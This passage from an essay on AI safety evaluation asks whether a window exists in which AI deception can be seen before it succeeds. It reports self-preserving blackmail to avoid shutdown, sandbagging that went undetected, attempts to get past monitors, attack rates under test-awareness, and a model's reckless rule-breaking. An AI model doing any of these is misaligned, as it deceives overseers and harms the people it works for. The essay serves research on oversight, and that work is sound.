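If training had changed nothing, Mythos 5.1 would still attack in 60% of the runs in which it didn't suspect a test. Even if it never attacked when it did suspect one, it would have to suspect a test in 99.5% of runs to bring the overall rate down to 0.3%. If it suspected one in 90% of runs, it would still attack in 6% of all runs, 20 times the rate that AISI saw. Unless the newer models recognised nearly every scenario as a test, whether or not they wrote that down, something besides awareness of being tested improved their behaviour.

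The same arithmetic also supports AISI's caution. If Mythos 5.1 suspected a test in 95% of runs and made all its attacks in the other 5%, it attacked in 6% of the runs where it did not suspect a test. That would be a tenth of Mythos 5's overall rate but far higher than the published 0.3%, and it would be the rate that matters in real use.

In Anthropic's own simulation, Mythos 5.1 still took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, eWeek reports. That rate need not match the model's 0.3% on the other test, which measures different acts, but it is too high to conclude that the model has simply stopped misbehaving.

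Researchers could largely settle the disagreement by using Apollo's method on the newer models. If they removed the suspicion from the models' reasoning and the attack rate stayed near zero, Anthropic's explanation would be much more plausible. If the rate climbed back towards 60%, the improvement would have been mostly an effect of the test. Suspicion that the models don't write down would be harder to remove, so it would be useful to later search records of the newer models' real work as a second check.

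### Minor lies, particular monitors and irreversible acts

Whether a window can be observed depends on the kind of deception, and for minor deception it usually can. Agents often tell small lies, users notice some of them, and developers can search for others. The window's dates will be approximate and some lies will never be found, but when thousands of agents tell the same kind of lie, people will probably discover at least some of the successful ones.

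Researchers can also observe the window for a given monitor, and here the sceptic's second step fails. When they instruct a model to get past a monitor, they know what the model did regardless of what the monitor concluded, so they can record the date of the first success. The main danger is that a model deliberately fails the test. OpenAI found that Astra could underperform undetected when told to, and a model that did so without being told would make E look later than it was. The date also applies only to that monitor and the tasks in the test.

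For deception with irreversible results, overseers might observe the start of a window but could not safely observe its end. They might, for example, catch a failed attempt to take control of a company's computers and learn a great deal from it. If the first attempt succeeded, they would learn E too late to use it, if at all. Before then, they could only extrapolate from lesser deceptions and from tests against particular monitors, and Yudkowsky and Soares's objection applies most strongly to that extrapolation.

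This is also why refuting the window is more conclusive than confirming it. A refutation may come years late, but no later discovery will restore the window. A confirmation shows only that systems up to a certain level of skill, with a certain amount to gain, failed visibly at deception before they succeeded. A more skilled system may not fail, and even the same system may wait when more is at stake.

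### Evidence that people would act on

An observed window is useful only if the people in charge believe what they see. In July 2025 AISI criticised many scheming tests for relying on anecdotes, lacking control conditions and inviting exaggerated conclusions. It compared them to 1970s research claiming that chimpanzees could use sign language. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports that David Sacks, who was President Trump's AI adviser at the time, took the criticism as proof that the method was "effectively designed to grab headlines".

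Sacks had a point about some of the tests. In Anthropic's best-known example, a model threatened to reveal a fictional user's affair to avoid being shut down, but only after the researchers had closed off one alternative after another. The study showed what a model could do in an extreme situation, but it also gave people who doubted the danger an easy reason to ignore it.

Evidence from inside a model avoids some of these problems because it could in principle reveal deceptive reasoning before the model does anything wrong. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that such evidence is still unlikely to persuade decision-makers by itself. Suppose a detector trained on a model's internal activity signals deception whenever the model does safety research, but the research looks fine to everyone who reads it. Executives would have to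 withdraw a profitable product because of a detection method they can't check themselves. The essay argues that most of them probably wouldn't, even if the method had strong scientific support.

The author sees better uses for the detector. Researchers could use it to find situations in which the model visibly misbehaves, or to test whether a new training method removes the problem. It could also help them interpret bad behaviour that is already visible. Anthropic has done this with Mythos 5, whose internal activity indicated that it was aware of breaking the rules during some of its reckless actions.

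The July incident shows how much easier it is to act on behaviour. Anyone can understand a fake identity and malicious code, and the people targeted were real. Anthropic notes that AISI has since stopped giving models internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests.

This kind of evidence becomes scarcer as models get better at deception, because a skilled deceiver may leave only a strange pattern in its internal activity, rather than the behaviour a clumsy one leaves, which everyone can understand. The time developers lose to disbelief (B) could therefore grow just as the window is closing.

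Redwood's author suggests preparing for this by making commitments in advance, perhaps even a legally binding contract between people who are more and less worried about misalignment. For example, a developer could agree to stop using a model for safety research if the model crossed a stated threshold on a detector that had already passed an independent test. Executives would find it much easier to accept a threshold before they knew which of their products would cross it. Current practice is less definite. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi tentatively agrees with Anthropic that the risk of misalignment from Mythos 5.2 is low, but complains that such ratings still depend on the company's overall impression of the data.
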